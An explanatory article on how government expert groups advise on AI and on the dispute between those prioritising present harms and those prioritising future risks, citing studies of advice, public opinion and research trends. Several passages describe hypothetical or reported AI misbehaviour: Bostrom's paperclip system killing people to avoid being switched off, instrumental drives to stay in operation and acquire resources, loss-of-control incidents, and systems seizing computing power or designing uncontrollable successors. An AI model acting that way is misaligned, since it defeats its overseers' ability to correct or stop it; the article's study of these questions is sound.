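# How government expert groups shape AI policy, and the dispute over present harms and future risks

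## What government expert groups on AI are and what they do

A government expert group on artificial intelligence (AI) is a body of people from outside government whom a government or an international organisation appoints to give advice, assess evidence or draft text. The members usually come from universities, companies and civil society organisations. They seldom make decisions themselves, and the ministers, legislators and regulators who do are usually free to reject their advice. The groups still matter because governments bring them questions that look technical but are partly political, above all which dangers of AI deserve attention first. Experts disagree about whether to start with harms that AI systems already cause or with risks from more capable systems that may come later.

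Expert advisory groups are much older than AI. *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) reported 47 expert advisory panels at the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2014 and 916 advisory committees in the US federal government in 2006. *Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees* (Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues, 2018) defines a scientific advisory committee as a group of people with relevant expertise who advise decision-makers mainly on the basis of research evidence. The AI groups fit that definition loosely, since governments also appoint lawyers, company staff and campaigners to them, but the broader term "expert advisory group" includes them.

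### Why governments ask outsiders

The political scientist Peter Haas traced the demand for experts to uncertainty. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he argued that officials who do not understand a technical process cannot predict what each policy would do, and may not even know which outcome would serve their own state. Raw data does not help them much unless someone interprets it, explaining causes and the probable results of acting. Haas added that officials often fail to notice how little they understand until a crisis forces them to look for help.

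A shortage of technical staff makes the problem worse. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote the rules for the expert panel under the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on AI), it let national authorities call on the panel, saying this would strengthen their capacity to enforce the Act (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, 2025). The EU relies on experts more than most governments do because so much of its work consists of common standards and market rules, as Allegra explains in *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (2026). Governments seeking outside knowledge about AI also have to check who funded it, because industry pays for much of the research. That funding skews the field toward commercial applications and away from the study of social effects, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*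 (2026).

Staffing cannot be the whole explanation, though. According to Haas, the US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. Throughout those years it also kept outside committees such as the Defense Science Board, which has advised the Defense Department since 1956. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) gives a reason that applies even to well-staffed ministries. Information passes through several layers of officials before it reaches the top of a bureaucracy, and any of them can remove parts of it, though few have anything to add. The people in charge then choose among options their subordinates prepared. An adviser with a secure job elsewhere can tell them what those officials left out.

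Expert groups can also be politically useful. Groux and colleagues note that researchers' participation may lend legitimacy to a decision and the process behind it. In a study summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed 35 senior WHO staff, who described committees as a way to meet technical needs and also to promote high-level political messages. Haas recorded that some scholars expected leaders to defer to whoever offers credible technical advice, while others expected them to defer only to advice that helps them do what they already wanted. Outsiders can rarely tell from an appointment alone whether technical or political motives weighed more.

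### Four kinds of group

Expert groups on AI are mandated bodies, meaning that a government or parliament sets them up with a task and an independent status. Reillon (2015), in *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the European Union*, distinguishes mandated bodies from external ones, such as academies, and internal ones, such as research services and chief scientific advisers. Part of the appeal of expert groups is that they spread influence among their members. In 2014 nine health and environment organisations asked the incoming Commission president to scrap the post of chief scientific adviser, arguing that it concentrated too much influence in one person.

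Groux and colleagues sort committees along six dimensions. The two most useful for distinguishing AI groups are whether a committee is time-limited or standing and whether it describes a situation or prescribes what to do about it. Adding whether a group has a role in enforcement gives four kinds of AI group.

- Temporary groups write recommendations and then dissolve. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI produced ethics guidelines and 33 policy and investment recommendations before its mandate ended in July 2020, as the European Commission records.
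- Standing committees advise a government for years across a broad remit. Congress provided for the US National AI Advisory Committee in 2020 to counsel the president on matters from competitiveness to legal rights, although NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page that the standards agency supporting the committee updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings.
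- Scientific panels summarise evidence and leave the choice of policy to governments. The United Nations has one of forty experts, whose task is to synthesise existing research in a report each year.
- Statutory panels have a part in enforcing a law. The sixty experts on the EU's Scientific Panel may send regulators a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and go into many products), under the European Commission's *Article 90*.

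The names of expert groups are a poor guide to what they do. The UN and the EU both call their bodies scientific panels, but only the EU's is involved in enforcement.

Groux and colleagues warn that officials may find a purely descriptive report of little use, while a committee that prescribes too much can lose legitimacy by intruding on the officials' role. They also report a view that temporary committees suit urgent questions and permanent ones suit long-term policy. The evidence for such advice is limited. Hoffman and colleagues found mostly case studies and opinion pieces on what makes these committees effective, and few rigorous empirical tests.

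### From the question to the outcome

The steps in a group's work are mandate, appointment, deliberation, text, uptake and, for some groups, later powers. Hoffman and colleagues use a similar sequence of six stages, from setting up the committee to evaluating it. In 1962 and 1963 a panel of the US President's Science Advisory Committee studied pesticides, and Primack and von Hippel's reconstruction of the case shows how much each step can affect the outcome.

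The mandate states in writing what a government asks of a group, by when and for whom. Groups rarely choose their own subject. The pesticide study began because the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, first as magazine articles, on the damage that DDT and similar chemicals were doing to wildlife. Richard Garwin, a member of the president's committee, handed out copies at its next monthly meeting and pressed for an independent investigation. The study started some months later, after President Kennedy had voiced concern. Primack and von Hippel thought that advisers mostly respond to issues others have raised, and that without Carson's book the government would probably have kept relying on the uncritical advice it already had.

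That advice came from committees of the National Academy of Sciences' research council, which differed from the president's panel largely in who was appointed. Several of the academy's members had close ties to pesticide manufacturers and to the Department of Agriculture, which both promoted farming and regulated pesticides. The president's panel included members of its parent committee, university faculty, the head of an agricultural research station and a conservationist from the Audubon Society. An earlier review of groups that write guidelines, which Hoffman and colleagues cite, found that a committee's composition affects what it recommends, but found little evidence on what the right composition would be.

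Deliberation covers the hearings, the argument and the rule for settling disagreements. The president's panel met over eight months. It heard chemical company scientists and agriculture officials, and questioned Carson for most of a day. The academy's wildlife committee had a rule that nothing could appear in a report unless the subcommittee concerned approved it unanimously. Groux and colleagues point out that where a committee needs consensus, a member who represents an industry or a ministry can veto any advice against that interest. The physicist Harvey Brooks thought the greatest hazard for advisory committees was "platitudinous consensus", more than open conflict. One remedy is to record minority views, which Sgard (2014), in *Scientific Advice for Policymaking*, lists among the lessons of a project by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

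The written report is what remains of an expert group's work, and two groups can write different reports about the same controversy. On pesticides, the academy's committee gave two pages to wildlife losses from agricultural pest control and seemed to avoid the hardest question, the build-up of persistent chemicals in food chains. The president's panel wrote that eliminating persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal.

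Uptake means that a group's recommendation appears in a law, a rule or a government decision. By that measure the pesticide panel did well, at least at first. When Kennedy released its report in May 1963, he had already asked the responsible agencies to carry it out. But while the panel was still at work, the Department of Agriculture had sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, on schedule with a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT, over the panel's vigorous objections. Campaigners and lawyers then needed about another decade to curb commercial misuse. A president can accept a recommendation long before practice changes, so any claim that a group "shaped policy" depends on which of the two is being measured.

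Most groups disband after giving their advice and have no further powers. A 2015 OECD study, quoted by Piotrowski, found that advisory bodies "usually consider that their role ends when the advice is provided". Primack and von Hippel regarded this as one of the most serious defects of temporary committees. They gave the example of the American supersonic airliner. A 1960 report had stressed the need to limit engine noise at takeoff and landing, but officials had forgotten this by the time they chose the engines. Statutory panels are one way to address this problem, because their members stay in place while regulators apply the law.

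### Three theories of advice

Scholars were debating the role of expert advisers before governments set up AI groups. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an introduction to the framework of his book *The Honest Broker*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke describes four ideal types of adviser, based on how they affect a decision-maker's options. The pure scientist wants no part in policy. The science arbiter answers questions that research can settle. The issue advocate tries to narrow the options, often to one. The honest broker tries to clarify or widen them, much as a travel website lists possible destinations and leaves the choice to the traveler. Pielke thinks committees are better than individuals at arbitration and brokering, because any one person has biases and lacks some of the relevant knowledge.

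By these definitions, a group that gives a government a short list of recommendations is closer to an issue advocate than to an honest broker, even if its title sounds neutral. Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and criticizes only "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it were a scientific finding.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, described scientists as a "fifth branch" of government in *The Fifth Branch*, her study of advisers at the US environmental and drug agencies. The book's main point, as she puts it in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy. This is because officials ask about matters that no single discipline covers, where the evidence is incomplete, so the experts answer with judgement. In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) argues that holding people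 to account for judgement differs from holding them to account for the truth. Governments tend to check whether the science is sound or whether the experts are unbiased. She wants them to also examine the advisory body, the institution through which the experts speak.

Primack and von Hippel's experience supports her here. They reported that advisers found it impossible to separate technical answers from policy, partly because they never had adequate information and partly because waiting for more was a decision too. Pielke's roles remain useful as a test of candour, but they do not let a committee rank an uncertain danger against a documented one without making a value judgement.

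Haas was more interested in how experts gain influence at all. He defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for valid knowledge, and a set of practices aimed at a common problem. Such a network gains influence by framing an issue before negotiations begin, and that influence can last if members take posts in government. Earlier studies of American policy had found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived, and Haas observed that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most later research had applied the idea too narrowly, to groups of scientists. The objection is relevant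 to AI, where expert groups also include lawyers and philosophers.

### Present harms and future risks

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause. Examples include hiring programs that mark down applicants from one ethnic group and cloned voices that fraudsters use to get money from a victim's relatives.

Future risks are harms that people expect from systems more capable than current ones. One is catastrophic misuse, such as an untrained person making a biological weapon with a system's guidance. Another is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its operators did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. The extreme case is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

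Two research communities work on these concerns. AI ethics researchers focus mainly on justice, rights and accountability, while AI safety researchers focus mainly on the reliability and control of highly capable systems. Some researchers belong to both. The two may be epistemic communities in Haas's sense, each with its own values and its own idea of good evidence. If so, a government that appoints experts from only one community should expect firmer advice but a narrower view of the problem than a government that appoints from both.

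The line between present harms and future risks also moves over time. According to the European Commission, the EU's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 whose topics included incidents of loss of control of AI models. Loss of control had counted as a future risk, but by then at least part of it was being reported as incidents.

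## What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree about technology, evidence and moral priority as well as timing, and people who agree on one of these often disagree on another. Researchers usually describe the dispute as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI, but timing alone doesn't explain it. Loss of control, for example, did not simply move from the long-term category to the near-term one when regulators began to discuss incidents of it.

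### Four distinctions in one pair of labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that writers had used "near-term" and "long-term" to refer to when an issue arises, what kind of technology it involves, how well people understand it, how many people it affects and how long its consequences last. Some switched meanings partway through. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced.

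Prunkl and Whittlestone reduced the list to four dimensions, each a spectrum. Police use of face recognition at demonstrations, for example, falls at different points on these spectrums.

| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the system? | Systems in use now | Much more advanced systems | Near-term, since police can buy the software today |
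| Impacts: when do the effects on society come? | At once | Far in the future | Near-term for a wrongful stop, long-term for changed habits of protest |
| Certainty: how well do researchers understand the effects? | Well | Poorly | Near-term for false matches, long-term for damage to democracy |
| Extremity: how large are the effects that get priority? | Any size | Very large | Near-term for one wrongful stop, long-term for a dictatorship that nobody can remove |

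Some effects of surveillance fall between the two ends of the scale. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites qualitative research by Murray and colleagues that documented self-censorship under surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The effect on public debate is therefore less certain than a false match, which a court can establish, but better supported than a forecast that democratic institutions will collapse. Where surveillance falls also depends on how long its effects last, which Prunkl and Whittlestone left out of their final four dimensions. A city can take down its cameras within months, but citizens may never be able to remove a government that has used them to find every opponent.

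A civil liberties lawyer and a researcher who fears permanent dictatorship could therefore want the same restriction on the same cameras, yet believe they are working on opposite kinds of problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone did most of their own work in this area, the later effects of fairly ordinary systems, because they thought both camps had neglected it.

The labels also encourage people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against him by citing survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

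Prunkl and Whittlestone found factual and moral disagreements behind the labels. The factual ones concern how fast AI will advance, how severe each harm is, and whether anyone can usefully influence events far in the future. The moral ones concern whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, and whether the worst-off should come first. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes what may be the largest factual gap. AI safety researchers generally think that if the technology keeps advancing, developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. AI ethics researchers generally consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues add that many people fit neither description.

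More evidence could narrow the disagreement about facts, but it could not settle how to weigh the claims of people alive today against those of future people. An expert group that votes on whether to prioritize "near-term" or "long-term" issues is therefore voting partly on moral questions.

### The case for putting present harms first

People who want to put present harms first argue that AI already has victims. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing. They listed worker exploitation and data theft, synthetic media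 that reproduce oppression and pollute public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people affected to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" directs attention to the systems and away from the companies responsible for them.

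People who prioritise future risks usually accept that those harmed today matter, but ask how many others matter too. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces this reply to a principle of equality. Someone who values all human lives equally may count future lives too, and there could be far more of those than present ones. Baum notes the irony that the principle behind opposition to racial bias in criminal sentencing also leads some people to neglect that bias and focus on the long term.

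Critics distrust the arithmetic behind this reply. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and a trillion people would otherwise live in the future. The expected gain is 0.01 × 1 trillion, or ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. No measure against discrimination could produce a comparable figure. But the one percent is somebody's judgement about an event without precedent, not a measured frequency. If the true reduction were one in a billion, the same calculation would give a thousand lives. AlgorithmWatch also objects on moral grounds that adding up benefits misrepresents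 the view of anyone who regards basic rights as limits on what others may do to a person, because someone with that view will not trade those rights for a larger benefit elsewhere.

These objections are strong against arguments that count trillions of future people. They are weaker against concern about AI catastrophe in general, because a one percent chance of killing all of the about eight billion people now alive would already mean 80 million expected deaths. That figure assumes the one percent estimate is right, so the argument still depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

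Critics also suggest that AI companies benefit from the speculation. In May 2023, after a public statement on extinction risk from AI, the linguist Emily Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from practices such as data theft and heavy energy use (Goudarzi, 2023). AlgorithmWatch argues that superintelligence is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because the company keeps profiting if the system stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if humanity ends. Bristow and colleagues list other possible gains, including publicity, recruitment, investment and rules burdensome enough to hold back competitors.

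*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that the claim of distraction lacks empirical support. A company can also profit from a belief that is true, but the incentive is still a good reason to look closely at who sits on an expert group. Some people who work on extreme risks also worry about conflicts of interest. In a 2023 profile of Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, TIME noted that many people in AI safety and governance work in industry, which makes them vulnerable to such conflicts.

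Some critics argue that work on present harms would also reduce extreme risks. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and Sridhar called extinction from a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", partly because such a system would first have to overcome many physical limits. They expected "multiple natural checkpoints" at which researchers could reduce the danger by working on tangible problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* does not find this a compelling reason to give existential risk less priority. Checkpoints help only if someone notices them in time and has the authority to act, so much depends on how fast events move. In the sudden scenario that Kasirzadeh describes, a system that acquires computing power gets better at acquiring more, and each round leaves people less able to intervene.

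### The case for putting future risks first

The main arguments for focusing on future risks are their scale and irreversibility. A government can withdraw a biased program and compensate at least some of its victims, but nobody can learn from an extinction and do better next time. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, describes an existential catastrophe as "the point where we failed".

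Bostrom did much to systematise the argument that AI could cause one. The argument relies on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, however harmful or trivial. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system has the single goal of making paperclips. Without any malice, it might kill people to keep them from switching it off, and then use their bodies as material.

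The two theses make such an outcome conceivable, but they do not establish that anyone will build the system. AlgorithmWatch charges proponents with technological determinism, saying that they begin by assuming superintelligence may arrive, come to treat its arrival as given, and stop asking whether people want it. Gebru and colleagues made a similar complaint about the 2023 letter, which referred to society adapting to the disruption AI would cause. The charge is only partly fair to the letter's signatories, because they were asking laboratories to stop, which makes sense only if people can choose how fast AI develops.

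Even someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may want time to prepare for it. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. Sceptics doubt that early work achieves much. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot there, he argued, so nobody could work on the problem productively. The Cambridge essay makes a partly similar argument, that abstract worries about human-level AI give little guidance for decisions about today's systems. It recommends studying the next 5 to 15 years, which are close enough for current research trends to be informative and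 far enough away to leave time to act.

Ng's comparison is less convincing now than when he made it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff of rival AI companies jointly asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that countries would need to "pace" AI development. They were particularly concerned about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Their request is hard to dismiss as marketing, although they did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they work for the firms whose influence critics fear.

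Existing systems also show early signs of future risks, such as the loss-of-control incidents on the EU Scientific Panel's agenda in October 2026. These incidents weaken the objection that researchers have nothing concrete to study. But the argument from irreversibility depends on a permanent loss of control, not just a temporary one. An AI ethics researcher could also reasonably count these incidents as present harms for which the company that built the model should be held accountable.

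### Proposals for common ground

Several authors have looked for ways to avoid choosing between present harms and future risks. Baum proposed replacing the division between "presentists" and "futurists" with one between "societalists", who want to develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want to develop it for its own sake. Societalists focused on either present or future AI could then promote concern for society as a norm among AI researchers, work on technical problems that matter for both present and future systems, and bring people who understand AI into government. Baum thought such norms might last because researchers who had learned to care about the safety of medical AI or self-driving cars would later bring the same concern to advanced systems.

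This scheme leaves out people who develop AI for money, though Gebru and colleagues blame the profit motive for the race towards ever larger systems. Baum also accepted that societalists would keep disagreeing about which effects to address, as people do in ordinary politics. Almost everyone on a government expert group is already a societalist in Baum's sense, so the realignment would not change the dispute there.

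In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that present policies, research directions and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people who study immediate problems could benefit from forecasting by those who study future risks. Their argument gives each side a reason to use the other's work, but the exchange is unequal, because it gives longtermists a reason to care about a present harm only if that harm changes the future. Baum had already observed that present cases of racial bias might have little long-term effect.

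AlgorithmWatch is even more pessimistic. It argues that real dialogue is impossible while one side uses a method that gives overwhelming weight to preventing extinction, because that framework "is designed to override the other". That seems right about people who strictly follow expected-value calculations, but it does not describe everyone who takes extreme risks seriously. Whittlestone, for example, has looked for solutions that address both present harms and extreme risks.

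In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure but keep their different reasons for it. The two communities could then cooperate on certain issues despite their wider disagreements. In the face recognition example, the civil liberties lawyer would support a restriction because of false matches and privacy, and the researcher who fears dictatorship would support it because of what a later government might do with the cameras.

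Exceptions are harder to agree on. Suppose the law lets police use the cameras to look for missing children. Someone worried about dictatorship could accept this if a court limited the cameras' use, but someone worried about false matches would object because the system could flag innocent people. Legislators need reasons to decide how wide an exception should be, so the two allies then have to state theirs.

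Kasirzadeh questions whether the two kinds of risk are separate. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a single superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh also describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken a society's institutions until a modest shock brings them down. Surveillance could contribute through a feedback loop in which governments watch citizens more, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

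Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an invented scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure household devices, mass unemployment and rights violations have eroded public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. No single AI system in the story could have ended civilisation by itself.

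One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, and leaves later research to find the thresholds at which accumulated harm becomes critical. Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne includes too few ways an existential threat could arise.

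Kasirzadeh's account is attractive for an expert group because it gives a member who cares only about extinction a reason to study surveillance and job loss. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. A hiring program that unfairly rejects a few hundred people may never contribute to any collapse, but those people still have a claim to redress as a matter of justice, which a theory of catastrophe can't account for.

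### Shared measures and forced choices

The two sides agree most easily on measures that let outsiders see what companies are doing. Gebru and colleagues rejected the 2023 letter but endorsed its call for watermarks and records of origin that help people tell real media from synthetic. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, which would help people investigating loss of control too. Whittlestone named oversight, accountability and closer scrutiny of technology companies as solutions to both present harms and future risks. Bristow and colleagues' examples of broad collaboration include open letters that called for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, legal protection for independent evaluators of AI, and the inclusion of general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act.

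The two sides also share research problems. In an essay for the Future of Life Institute (2018), Viktoriya Krakovna named two: interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a system fail.

In 2023 a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton agreed that present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat, which quoted a member of the group, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson. A ministry can easily endorse that statement until it has to divide a budget between the two. Krakovna saw little trade-off in funding or talent, partly because people work on what they already care about, so someone concerned mainly with social justice is more likely to choose algorithmic bias than superintelligence. This is plausible for donors and academics, but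 it applies poorly to a public agency, which has a single annual budget and can assign its staff as it chooses. Whittlestone acknowledged that trade-offs sometimes arise. She also told TIME that she was "almost worrying" that attention to extreme risks had gone too far, while British policymakers neglected inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power.

A law's definitions can limit it to one of the two concerns even when its preamble mentions both. If a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, it applies to the developers of the most capable systems but does not cover a small hiring program that discriminates. If it covers uses such as hiring and policing, it includes that program, but regulators may have no authority over a powerful model before anyone uses it for such purposes. Legislators can write both kinds of rule, but each brings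 its own duties, exemptions and opponents, and a legislature short of time may pass only one.

Enforcement staff are even harder to share. An inspector looking for discrimination in hiring needs applicants' records, statisticians and employment lawyers. A regulator checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs biologists, security specialists and access to the model, preferably before its release. Kasirzadeh also recommends different kinds of organisation for the two kinds of risk: central control with international monitoring for decisive risks, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and, for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data.

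Kasirzadeh would combine work on present harms and future risks in a tiered system. A large government could perhaps staff such a system, but an office with twenty posts would have to choose between the two. Bristow and colleagues suggest giving different concerns to different teams within a government. That might stop the two camps from blocking each other, but someone would still have to decide how many people each team gets.

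## Whether attention to future risks crowds out present harms

The charge that each side crowds out the other is a causal claim. It means that one concern gets less attention than it would have had if the other had not grown. In public opinion, people who read about extinction would worry less about discrimination or fraud. In research, AI safety would take papers, people or money from AI ethics. In government, ministers and legislators would spend limited time and budgets on one concern at the other's expense. The setting matters because a person can worry about two things at once, whereas an office has to divide a fixed number of posts. Researchers have tested the claim about opinion with experiments, the claim about research only indirectly, and the claim about governments hardly at all.

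### Public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats from AI. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be, though not every study used all three ratings.

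The headlines about existential risk made people take it more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
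|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses, because dozens of tests will produce some striking results by chance. Six of the seven changes are upward, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, about 5% of the scale's range. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third study did not find a similar drop. Hoes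 and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

Participants in the experiments saw five headlines once, whereas critics of existential-risk talk worry about years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk on a separate scale, so they could report more concern about one risk without reporting less about another. The first two studies included rankings, which force a choice, but the article tests the distraction claim on ratings. Its regressions also cover only the existential headlines, so they do not test the opposite worry, that news about present harms makes people dismiss future risks.

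Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the result supports. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cited it as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Other evidence also suggests that talk of extinction has not dominated public thinking about AI. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), news coverage focuses more than academic research does on tangible effects on society, such as misinformation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy and policy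 organisations, argued that messages centred on existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long, and cited evidence that public concern rises when the message is instead about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### How the two fields have grown

Ethics research at ten leading conferences did not shrink as safety research grew, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%.

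Safety therefore overtook ethics while ethics kept growing. Both could grow because the conferences expanded from 6,946 papers to 20,160. At the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, against 6.4% for safety, although the number of ethics papers was still higher than in 2020. But nobody knows how many ethics papers researchers would have written if safety had stayed small, so these figures can't establish whether safety crowded out ethics.

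The growth of safety research is also a poor measure of attention to catastrophic risks. About 72% of the safety papers concerned interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The field has not turned to present harms either. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

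Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in research on racial harm. They found 254 papers that focused on race, and 139 of them appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5% of all the papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition, based on the frameworks of frontier AI companies and the field's own research agendas. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that race research falls under ethics partly because of this definition, so they also examined the vocabulary of each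 abstract. Only three of the 254 abstracts described the racial harm in the language of safety. Several papers found that toxicity filters or alignment training, which developers use to make models safer, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers still framed the problem as one of ethics.

The vocabulary result is more convincing than the count of eight papers, because that count depends on which papers the definition of safety includes. The vocabulary result suggests that a funder or government that adopts the narrow definition will miss most research on race, including research on harm from safety measures. It does not show that safety research displaced that work. Race-focused papers made up 5–7% of ethics research every year, and their number rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025.

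### How far the two fields ignore each other

Two fields can also lose touch while both are growing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how much AI ethics and AI safety researchers discuss each other's fields. It covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest from an earlier collection of safety papers and 35 safety laboratories and researchers.

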